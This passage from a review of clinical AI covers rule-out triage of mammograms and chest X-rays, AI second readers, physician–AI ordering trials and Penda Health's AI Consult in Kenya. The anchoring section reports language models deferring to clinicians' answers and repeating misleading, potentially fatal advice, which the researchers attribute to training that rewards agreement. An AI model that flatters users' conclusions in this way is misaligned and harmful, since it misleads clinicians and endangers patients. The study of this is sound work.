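| 8,000 | 12 | 99.85% | 85.0% | 3.4% |

The negative predictive value barely changes between the rows, although the number of missed cancers rises twelvefold. The same problem appears in real data from an emergency department, where 4 of 346 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung. According to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, the AI found three of the four and had a negative predictive value of 99.7%. Software that called every X-ray normal would have scored 98.8%.

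Some researchers choose the threshold to reach a workload target. In one simulation that Sossavi and colleagues review, the team picked in advance a score that would exclude about half of the examinations. But a threshold chosen on one set of images may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography AI ran at 12 NHS sites without affecting anyone's care, the threshold needed recalibrating because the new data differed from the earlier data.

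Studies on stored images suggest that a favourable threshold exists. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 examinations by tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that produces a stack of thin image slices. AI triage could have removed about 70% of the human reading while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The 2.7% excludes cancers that both the AI and the original radiologists missed.

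### The AITIC trial

Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested rule-out prospectively in the AITIC trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a screening unit in Córdoba, Spain, applied two strategies to the images of each of 31,301 women. Under the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. Under the AI strategy, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 and closed those scoring 1 to 7 as normal. Two radiologists read the rest with its support. (In MASAI, one radiologist still read the low-risk mammograms.) No woman depended on the AI alone, because two radiologists also read her images under the standard strategy.

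| | Standard strategy | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations closed by AI | 0 | 19,917 |
| Readings by radiologists | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers detected | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Positive predictive value of a recall | 13.2% | 13.2% |

The AI strategy reduced the reading workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection by 15.2%, but it also raised recalls by 14.8%. The trial's abstract, reproduced in cancer.fr's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6% for that rise. The whole interval is above the 5% margin the researchers had set, so the strategy failed the test on recalls. Allegretto mistakenly reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it passed.

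The two strategies together found 252 cancers, 11 of them in examinations that the AI had closed, or about one in every 1,800 closed examinations. The same number of examinations chosen at random would have contained about 160 of the 252, so the software was good at recognising low-risk images. The 11 cancers were mostly subtle. According to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), 10 of them (91%) were detected by only one of the two standard readers.

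ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares these 11 cancers with the 54 that only the AI strategy found. This comparison favours the AI strategy too much because it omits 13 cancers that the standard strategy found but radiologists working with the AI missed in examinations the AI had not closed. The correct figures are 24 and 54.

AI cannot detect cancers by closing cases as normal, so the higher detection rate must have come from the examinations that radiologists still read. In that group, the AI strategy found 228 cancers and the standard strategy found 187. These 41 extra cancers outnumbered the 11 lost through rule-out. A programme could probably keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss by having radiologists read every examination with AI support. That would save no readings, so the case for rule-out in AITIC depends on the reduction in workload.

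The benefit also depended on the type of image. On ordinary digital mammograms, detection rose by 1.6 per 1,000 and the recall rate by 1.3 percentage points. With tomosynthesis, neither changed much, yet nine of the 11 cancers in examinations that the AI closed were in this group. That is roughly one cancer per 1,000 closed tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one per 5,400 closed mammograms. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to set the threshold separately for each type of image.

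The trial could not compare interval cancers between the two strategies, because women went on to further care if either strategy found their cancer. The AI strategy found 35% more carcinomas in situ but only 10.1% more invasive cancers, and some of the in situ cases might never have caused harm.

Radiologists' total work fell by less than the 63.6% cut in readings, because radiologists also assess the women they recall. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that a rise in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would take up more time than a programme saves by replacing one of its two readers with AI. In AITIC, the rise in recalls was less than a third as large and the cut in readings was bigger, so part of the time saving probably remains.

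### A certificate to close mammograms

Transpara's certificates do not cover rule-out. Vara's certificate, announced in September (Vara, 2026), was the first to cover it for any breast-imaging AI. It applies only to organised screening, and at least one radiologist still reads every examination the software doesn't close.

Vara pairs the software with a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets the threshold at each site and tracks changes in the mammography equipment, daily performance signals, and cancer detection and recall rates. If a signal leaves its permitted range, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything. A programme that had cut its radiologist staff to match the reduced workload could not resume full reading immediately.

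The main published evidence behind the certificate is PRAIM, a German study of about 463,000 women that Vara cites. As The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out, PRAIM tested double reading with AI support, not AI clearing mammograms alone. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, but they chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. PRAIM suggests that Vara's software can recognise suspicious images, but it doesn't show how many cancers would be missed if nobody read the images the software closed.

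Vara itself says that programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". Adoption depends on national guidelines, and England's still require two readers. The certificate gives guideline writers an actual product to consider.

### Chest X-rays

Oxipit had such a certificate in radiology before Vara, for software that reports chest X-rays without abnormalities, according to Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. Chest X-rays are a harder case than screening mammograms because most of the patients have symptoms and the software must exclude dozens of conditions.

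Early results on stored images were encouraging. *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, published by Diagnostic Imaging, describes a study of 1,529 patients in which Oxipit's software flagged 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, while radiologists' reports identified 72.3%. For critical abnormalities, the software flagged 99.8% and the reports identified 93.5%, so many of the findings missing from the reports were probably minor. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) says that in a later Danish study, AI could have reported more than 20% of all chest X-rays with fewer clinically relevant errors than current practice.

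*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test, in which a commercial model analysed 63,083 X-rays from live cases at five NHS hospital sites over 12 months, without affecting care. The model classed 12,422 of them, or 20%, as normal. Expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses. The paper reports this as 0.05% of all the X-rays, but the relevant rate for a patient whose X-ray the AI would have closed is 31 out of 12,422, or about one in 400.

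The saving was small because the model, with a sensitivity of 97% but a specificity of only 35%, also flagged most normal cases. Nash and colleagues found the same trade-off in other studies, where thresholds that gave a sensitivity above 99% reduced specificity to between 28% and 67%. Rule-out could close a larger share of cases in preventive check-ups, where abnormalities appear on only 1% to 20% of chest X-rays, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*.

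LungIMPACT also suggests how rule-out might affect patients like the man with the cough in the previous section. Of the 558 people in the trial who had lung cancer, 55 had an X-ray that the AI classed as normal. Radiologists had reported an abnormality on 22 of these. If the AI had closed the cases it classed as normal, those 22 patients would not have had an abnormality reported. However, the software's threshold was not meant for rule-out, and some of the tumours may have been invisible on the X-ray.

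A patient may need further tests even when AI correctly reports an X-ray as normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan. A radiologist can recommend one after reading the request, but software that analyses only the image doesn't have that information. Autonomous reporting is also currently illegal in the UK, where a human must sign off each report. Patients may also object. In a survey by the Royal College of Radiologists, 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI.

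### Diabetic eye screening

Autonomous AI has a longer history in eye care. Primary care clinics use IDx-DR, the diabetic retinopathy software from the previous section. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, and The Next Web calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

Clinicians check only the software's positive results. Patients with a positive result see an eye specialist, who can correct a false alarm, but those with a negative result go home, and any missed disease may go unnoticed until the next screening. When the software misses disease, the arrangement therefore works the same way as rule-out.

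Usual care can be quite different, though. In European breast screening, rule-out removes two human readings that every woman would have had. In a primary care clinic, some of the patients might otherwise never have gone for an eye examination. Even software that misses some disease would be an improvement for them, but it has to match the specialist for patients who would have seen one anyway. A study of such a system should therefore measure both how many people get screened and how accurately the software reads their photographs.

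### What clinicians lose when they don't see the closed cases

Radiologists normally discover some of their errors when a colleague reads the same patient's images and disagrees. Nash and colleagues point out that hospitals cannot audit these discrepancies if no radiologist has read the case, and that staff report too few problems with medical devices for incident reports to make up for the missing audits.

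The cases left for radiologists also include a higher proportion with disease. In AITIC, known cancers made up 0.8% of all examinations but 2.1% of those left for radiologists under the AI strategy. Someone who sees mostly suspicious images may become quicker to call an image abnormal, which would raise recalls. They also get fewer easy cases between the difficult ones. Trainees get less practice at recognising a normal image, which some consider harder than spotting disease, according to Nash and colleagues.

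The usual proposal is for radiologists to re-read a random sample of the closed cases, as in the previous section's example. Re-reading 5% of the examinations that the AI closed in AITIC would have added only about 1,000 readings to the 22,768 that radiologists still did. But a sample of that size would be slow to reveal a change in the software. If the rate of known cancers among closed examinations doubled from AITIC's 11 per 20,000 to 22, auditors would need to re-read about 20,000 closed examinations to have about a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. With a 5% sample, they would reach that number only after the AI had closed 400,000 examinations.

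The auditors would also miss some cancers. Most of the 11 cancers in AITIC had been missed by one of two radiologists, so a single re-reading would probably miss many cancers of this kind. A programme can also count interval cancers among women whose cases the AI closed. This covers every closed case instead of a sample, but the results take up to two years.

Other changes show up much sooner. If a site's AI normally closes 64% of examinations but closes 75% one week, staff can see within days that the equipment, the patients or the software has changed. They can then stop closing cases while they investigate, before they know whether the AI has missed any cancers.

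Sampling may be more useful as practice for radiologists than as a source of statistics on the software. Nash and colleagues suggest returning some randomly chosen normal X-rays to radiologists' worklists and having trainees report cases that the AI has classed as normal. Each reading both checks the software and gives a clinician practice. The check works best if the reader doesn't know which cases the AI has already closed.

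## AI as a second opinion, and whether it should speak first or last

When AI provides a second opinion, it and a clinician both judge the same case, so either can correct the other. This check is missing when an AI system closes a case as normal without a clinician's review. How much a second opinion reduces mistakes depends on whether each reader judges the case without seeing the other's answer, and on what the clinic does when the answers differ.

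### What a second reader adds

Suppose two readers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the clinic acts when either reader flags a case, sensitivity is 96%, as in the earlier example of a radiologist and software. But specificity falls, because both readers have to clear a healthy woman:

specificity = 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%

If the clinic acts only when both readers flag the case, it misses many more cancers but raises hardly any false alarms:

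sensitivity = 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%

specificity = 1 − (0.05 × 0.05) = 99.75%

Arbitration, which here brings in a third reader only when the first two disagree, is a compromise between these rules. The table applies each rule to 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, and assumes that all three readers are equally good.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
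| One reader | 80% | 95% | 80 | 495 |
| Act if either flags | 96% | 90.25% | 96 | 965 |
| Act only if both flag | 64% | 99.75% | 64 | 25 |
| Arbitrate disagreements | 89.6% | 99.3% | 90 | 72 |

With arbitration, the team finds more cancers than a single reader and raises far fewer false alarms, but every woman needs a second reading and about 970 need a third. The table probably overstates the benefit of arbitration, because cases on which two competent readers disagree tend to be hard for the arbiter too.

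It also assumes unrelated mistakes, whereas real readers often miss the same faint tumours. Let ρ be the correlation between the two readers' misses, which is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both readers always miss the same cancers. If either flag is enough, then:

sensitivity = 80% + 16% × (1 − ρ)

If the two readers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, sensitivity is 88%, and half of the gain from the second reader is lost. If false alarms overlap to the same degree, specificity is 92.6% instead of 90.25%, which partly compensates. At a correlation of 1, the second reader adds nothing. If the errors were unrelated, acting on a flag from either reader would find 20% more cancers than a single reader. RSNA's *AI Performs Comparably to Human Readers of Mammograms* reports that double reading in practice finds 6 to 15% more. The difference is probably partly because both readers miss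 some of the same cancers, and partly because arbiters dismiss some real ones.

The table also shows that agreement between readers is much stronger evidence of cancer when they read independently. A woman flagged by one reader has a 14% chance of cancer (80 of 575). If both readers flag her independently, the chance is 72% (64 of 89). But if the second reader just copies the first, the chance is still 14%, even though her record shows two flags.

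An AI system learns to read images in a different way from a radiologist, so it may miss different cancers. If it does, it could be a more useful second reader than another radiologist of the same skill.

### AI as an independent reader of mammograms

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial that ran from April 2021 to June 2022, tested this idea on 55,581 women. Two radiologists and an AI program independently read every mammogram, and a consensus discussion decided whom to recall, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers on the same mammograms. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Allegretto's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* (2023) reports that replacing one radiologist with AI also reduced false positives.

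An AI second opinion can help only if the people who settle disagreements take it seriously, and the radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD trial's consensus discussions may have given the AI's flags too little weight. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, found that recalled women were more likely to have cancer if the AI had flagged them than if a radiologist had. The AI's flags may simply have been better, or the radiologists may have wanted stronger evidence before acting on a flag from software than on one from a colleague. The researchers thought the radiologists did treat the two kinds of flag differently, and that the trial may therefore understate what the AI could contribute.

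Replacing one of two radiologists with AI does not always raise detection. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) for breast cancer screening*, a cohort study from the BreastScreen programme, one radiologist plus AI with arbitration cut total reading volume by 41.4% and lowered recall, but found slightly fewer cancers than two radiologists. The radiologist and the AI disagreed more often than two radiologists did, so more cases needed arbitration. However, the AI flagged some interval cancers that the radiologists had missed.

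A German study kept both radiologists and added AI as a third reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) covered 15,356 women at six sites of one screening unit. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the output of Transpara, the program from the AITIC trial. A mammogram went to a consensus conference if either radiologist found it suspicious or if Transpara gave it the top score of 10. At the conference, the radiologists could see the AI's result.

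| Readers | Cancers found | Cases for the conference | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 110 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

Only the last row describes what the clinic did; the researchers worked out the other rows from the same readings. Adding AI to two radiologists raised cancer detection by 9.5% (95% confidence interval 4.7% to 16.8%). The ten extra cancers came with 861 more cases for the conference and 149 more recalls. That is about 15 recalls per extra cancer, roughly twice as many as with the human second reader in the Dutch study described earlier.

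The AI and the radiologists missed different cancers. Of 14 lobular cancers, which often distort the breast tissue without forming a clear lump, the AI detected 13 and an average radiologist seven. However, all nine invasive cancers that only the AI found had a hormone-sensitive, slow-growing profile, so some might never have caused harm. The AI missed 13 cancers that the radiologists found, and four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive type. A programme that replaced one radiologist with AI might therefore find more cancers overall while missing some of the most dangerous ones. Four cases are too few to establish this. Lehnen and colleagues also point out that MASAI, where AI replaced one of the two readers for most women, found more slow-growing cancers and more of the other types.

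The study cannot show how many cancers all three readers missed, because the researchers did not follow the women long enough for interval cancers to appear. The 115 cancers include only those that at least one reader found, so every combination of readers looks more sensitive than it was.

The conference workload also depends on how the programme handles cases that only the AI flagged. In an earlier study that Lehnen and colleagues describe, a single radiologist reviewed these cases instead of a full conference, and detection still rose by 7%. The later GEMINI study also included an extra AI read.

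### Seventy physicians, with AI first or second

Radiologists and mammography software can easily work separately, since both start from the same image. With a language model, the physician has to type or paste in the case, and may add an opinion while doing so. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians do better if they get the model's analysis before or after forming their own.

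Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, worked through up to six written cases in an hour. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. Two physicians scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

Physicians in the AI-first group pasted the case into the AI system and read its analysis before writing their answers. Those in the AI-second group first wrote their answers using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then gave the system both the case and their answers, and could revise. In both groups, physicians could discuss the case with the system, which could also produce a table comparing its diagnoses with theirs and criticising each one.

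| | Average score | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | 146 |
| AI second | 82% | 146 |
| AI first | 85% | 108 |

Both groups did better with AI, but the trial could not establish which order was better overall. The group that saw AI first did three percentage points better, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first. The planned sample was large enough to detect a difference of 10 points, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller but still worthwhile advantage.

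AI first had a clearer advantage on what the researchers called clinically actionable decisions, meaning the final diagnosis and the next steps. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16. These decisions matter most to a patient, but this was one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that its authors call exploratory. Order was also not the only difference between the groups, because physicians in the AI-second group saw the comparison table automatically, while those in the AI-first group had to ask for it.

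The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the answers that the AI-second group wrote before consulting the system, so the rise from 75% to 82% is a before-and-after comparison in the same people. Some of them might have improved their answers just by looking at the case again. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would have shown how much of the seven-point rise came from the second look.

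Some revisions made answers worse. On the actionable decisions, scores in the AI-second group rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8%. All but one of these drops were one point out of four. Fourteen of the 43 physicians in this group typed nothing to the AI beyond the required input, yet all 14 revised something after reading its output.

The AI alone scored at least as well as the physicians who used it. The paper gives its score as 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract, and neither AI-assisted group differed significantly from it. This makes it harder to conclude which order is best. When the AI is more accurate than the physicians, an order that makes them follow it more closely will raise their scores, whether or not they reason well. With a weaker AI, or on cases where its mistakes are harder to spot, the same order could lower their scores.

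### Anchoring in both directions

People who see a suggested answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, even when it is poor. Psychologists call this *anchoring*. Everett and colleagues suspected that anchoring affected physicians in the AI-first group, as earlier studies had found in radiology. Anchoring is one cause of automation bias, in which people follow an automated suggestion that their own evidence contradicts.

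The researchers also found that the AI anchored on the physicians. In the AI-second group, the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. The person running the sessions noticed that it did not seem to do this, so the team compared 29 of its analyses from each group with physicians' initial answers. The AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of analyses when it had received those answers, and in 3% when it had received only the case. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% of analyses with the physician's answers and 24% without them. The team had not planned this check in advance, and it covered only two of the six cases, but the gap for diagnoses is very large.

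Language models are trained partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. Everett and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more likely to agree with its user. A physician will find this hard to notice because the output looks like a separate analysis that reached the same conclusion, and she may become more confident without good reason.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, examined when this influence helps and when it harms. It used 61 published case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight language models. Each model received the case alone, with an expert's reasoning, or with misleading reasoning whose list of diagnoses omitted the correct one. The clinicians' reasoning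 was written for the experiment.

With the expert's reasoning, the models included the correct diagnosis in their lists 20.4 percentage points more often on average. With the misleading reasoning, they did so 5.4 points less often. The gain is worth less than its size suggests because the expert's list already contained the correct diagnosis. A model could improve its score by repeating that diagnosis, which would tell the expert nothing new. The loss affects clinicians who have not thought of the correct diagnosis, when they most need a second opinion.

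The loss varied greatly between models. GPT-4o, an older model, lost 29.8 points, while one configuration of Gemini 3 Pro lost nothing. The models also repeated harmful advice from the misleading reasoning, including next steps that expert raters judged could injure or kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, and the Gemini configuration repeated 11.1%.

Lopez and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, they ran the same model 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs, which reduced the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average. In the other, they told three models that the clinician was unsure, and the models recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input while keeping the benefit of expert input.

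A simpler safeguard is to run the AI on the case before adding the clinician's opinion, and to hide its answer until she has recorded hers. Neither can then anchor on the other's conclusion. The mammography studies used this arrangement, which shows that the order in which the AI and the clinician form their judgements matters less than what each sees beforehand. Hiding the clinician's conclusion still does not make the AI fully independent, because any case notes she wrote reflect what she thought worth asking and recording.

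### Does seeing the AI first mean following it more?

In a Chinese study, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first ended up further from it than those who made their own diagnosis first, the opposite of what anchoring would predict. The study, *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI system called PULSE on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. Five junior specialists used it serially, making their own diagnosis first and then revising it. Three other junior specialists and three residents, who are doctors still in training, used it concurrently, with its output available from the start.

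Serial and concurrent use gave similar accuracy. The serial group's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 48% to 56% of cases, depending on the physician. With concurrent use, the range was 45% to 60% for specialists and 49% to 62% for residents. PULSE alone was correct in 57% of cases, and junior specialists without it averaged 35%.

But the serial group's results followed the AI's much more closely, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for specialists who used it concurrently. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that concurrent use preserves independent judgement. A physician who has already committed to a diagnosis has to choose between it and the AI's, and may adopt the AI's, while one who sees the AI's suggestions from the start may use them as one source of ideas among several.

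But a low correlation isn't necessarily good. Physicians in the concurrent group were right where the AI was wrong in 4% to 17% of cases, but wrong where it was right in 7% to 24%, so their independence sometimes led them to miss correct diagnoses. The groups were also tiny and made up of different people, so individual habits could explain much of the difference between them. Neither this study nor the inconclusive result in Everett and colleagues gives good reason to expect one order to be more accurate everywhere.

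Many experienced clinicians prefer to examine the patient before consulting AI. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, most of whom had used AI. One dermatologist warned that clicking the AI button before making an assessment would "adversely influence your decision-making process". One general practitioner's team deliberately examined every patient before running the AI. Several melanographers, technicians who photograph and screen skin, had noticed new colleagues using the AI as a guide and worried that these colleagues would not learn to judge for themselves.

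Examining a case before seeing the AI's opinion protects the clinician's judgement, but does not ensure that she will use that opinion. Many of those interviewed used AI mainly to confirm decisions they had already made. "I quite like it when AI agrees with me," said one melanographer. Others consulted it only when they were unsure, and a dermatologist said that if a colleague or an AI disagreed, "I think I just do what I feel". If clinicians disregard disagreement, a second opinion may reassure them but changes no diagnoses. Those who consult AI only when unsure also get no help with mistakes they are confident about.

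### Checking in the background

An AI system has to check cases without being asked if it is to catch mistakes a clinician feels sure about. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, has tested this approach on a large scale. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's first AI tool gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. In January 2025, Penda introduced AI Consult, a version that runs automatically.

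*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that gives clinicians a second opinion. When a clinician completes an important part of the patient's record, such as the notes, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o and, within about three seconds, shows one of three signals. Green means no concern. Yellow means a moderate concern, which the clinician can choose to read. Red opens a warning that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still ignore the advice.

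The developers first considered running these checks when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Such a check therefore has to come after the clinician has formed a judgement but before she has shared it with the patient.

Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, reviewed a sample of 5,666 records. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%), or about one fewer error for every 18 visits. They also made 13% fewer treatment errors.

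These results come from the period after Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to act on the warnings. In the first month, diagnostic errors fell by only 6.4%, which could easily have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about the same rate at which warnings would have remained in the comparison group, where the software ran without showing clinicians its output. Penda then appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, coached individuals, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved warnings compared with others'. The rate fell to 20%. The software and its access to the record stayed the same, but its effect was much larger once Penda pushed clinicians to respond.

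The reviewers judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so a better record may reflect better care or only better notes. The reviewers also agreed only modestly with each other about which records contained errors. When staff telephoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

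*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a later randomised trial at Penda, with patients' health as the main outcome. The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers and followed them for 14 days. They counted treatment failures, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned hospital transfer or a missed diagnosis. These occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

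The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, but it could have missed a modest one. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from software that offers advice. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest gain would take more than 100,000 patients. An expert panel did rate the recorded diagnoses as more appropriate in the AI group, where the odds of a better rating were 74% higher.

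The effect on health may have been small because clinicians often did not fully follow the tool's warnings. The panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions on how far to follow it were justified in just 28.4% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for using the tool.

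When clinicians do respond, they can catch serious illness. Michigan Public (2026) quotes a Penda clinician, Njeri, who credits AI Consult with prompting her to refer a child. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment.

AI Consult works from the clinician's own notes, so it is not an independent second opinion in the sense of the mammography studies. It can flag a temperature missing from the notes, but not a rash the clinician overlooked. It also receives the clinician's diagnosis, and in Lopez and colleagues' experiments, misleading diagnoses harmed the performance of its underlying model, GPT-4o, more than that of any other model tested. Penda's instructions tell it to look for problems, which may make it less likely to agree, but its signals still missed many errors. Korom and colleagues compared the final signal for each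 diagnosis, including the hidden signals from the comparison group, with the physicians' reviews. The reviewers found an error in 46.2% of the diagnoses with a red signal and 20.5% of those with a green one.

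## Whether clinician and AI together do better than either alone

The usual argument for giving clinicians AI, instead of replacing them with it, is that each will correct some of the other's mistakes, so the two together will diagnose more accurately than either alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*. It depends on how good the AI's output is and what the clinician decides to do with it.

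### What a pair needs

Suppose a clinician and an AI system answer the same yes-or-no question about 100 patients. The clinician is right about 80 of them and the AI about 85:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 70 | 10 |
| Clinician wrong | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 75 patients, and neither can correct the five mistakes they share. On the other 25, one of them is right and the clinician has to choose:

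patients diagnosed correctly = 70 + 25 × (share of disagreements she settles correctly)

If she always chose correctly, the pair would be right about 95 patients. If she chose by coin toss, the pair would be right about 82.5 on average, better than her own 80 but worse than the AI's 85. To beat the AI, she has to choose correctly in more than 60% of the disagreements. A study that compares the pair only with the unaided clinician sets an easier standard.

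A clinician and an AI also gain little from working together if both make the same errors, as with two readers of a mammogram, but they often make different ones. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested ConfiDx, a language model that also reports when it is unsure, on 200 hospital cases. Medical experts got 38 of the cases wrong, and ConfiDx disagreed with them on 28 of those and on 14 of the 162 they got right. The experts were wrong in two-thirds of the cases where ConfiDx disagreed with them, but in only 6% of the cases where it agreed. But using ConfiDx did not substantially improve the accuracy of their diagnoses. An expert can learn from a disagreement that something may be wrong and still not know the right answer. ConfiDx alone was also less accurate than the experts, so many of its alternative diagnoses were probably wrong.

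One way around this problem is to combine separate judgements by a fixed rule. In the German screening study described earlier, one radiologist and AI together found more cancers than either did alone, because a flag from either was enough to send a case to the conference. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar advantage for written cases. But when one clinician sees the AI's output before making the diagnosis, she has to combine the two judgements herself.

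### Automation bias and automation neglect

A clinician can err by giving the AI's output too much weight or too little. In the earlier example of the man with a cough and a faint shadow on his chest X-ray, suppose the radiologist notices the shadow but reports the X-ray as normal because the software found nothing. She shows automation bias, which the previous section described. Now suppose the software flags the shadow and such flags are usually right, but she treats the flag as a weak hint and reports the X-ray as normal. She shows *automation neglect*, which means giving the AI's suggestion less weight than its accuracy warrants.

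Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, express both errors in one equation. It uses odds, the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that he doesn't:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's output is in people with the disease than in people without it. When that output is new information, b and d should both equal 1. Automation bias means b is larger than d, and automation neglect means b is smaller than d.

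Suppose the radiologist's own reading gives a 20% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's output is eight times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The odds should rise to 2 to 1, a 67% chance. With d at 1, she would estimate 41% if b were 0.5 and 85% if b were 1.5.

### Early experiments

A 2024 trial made many researchers doubt that a clinician working with a strong AI would automatically perform well. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave fifty physicians an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, with or without access to GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher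 than the conventional-resources group. The physicians with GPT-4 therefore missed most of what it could have contributed, either because they did not ask for it in the right way or because they did not accept it.

The same pattern appeared outside medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform the person when the person was more accurate than the AI, and to underperform the AI when the AI was more accurate.

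Other researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

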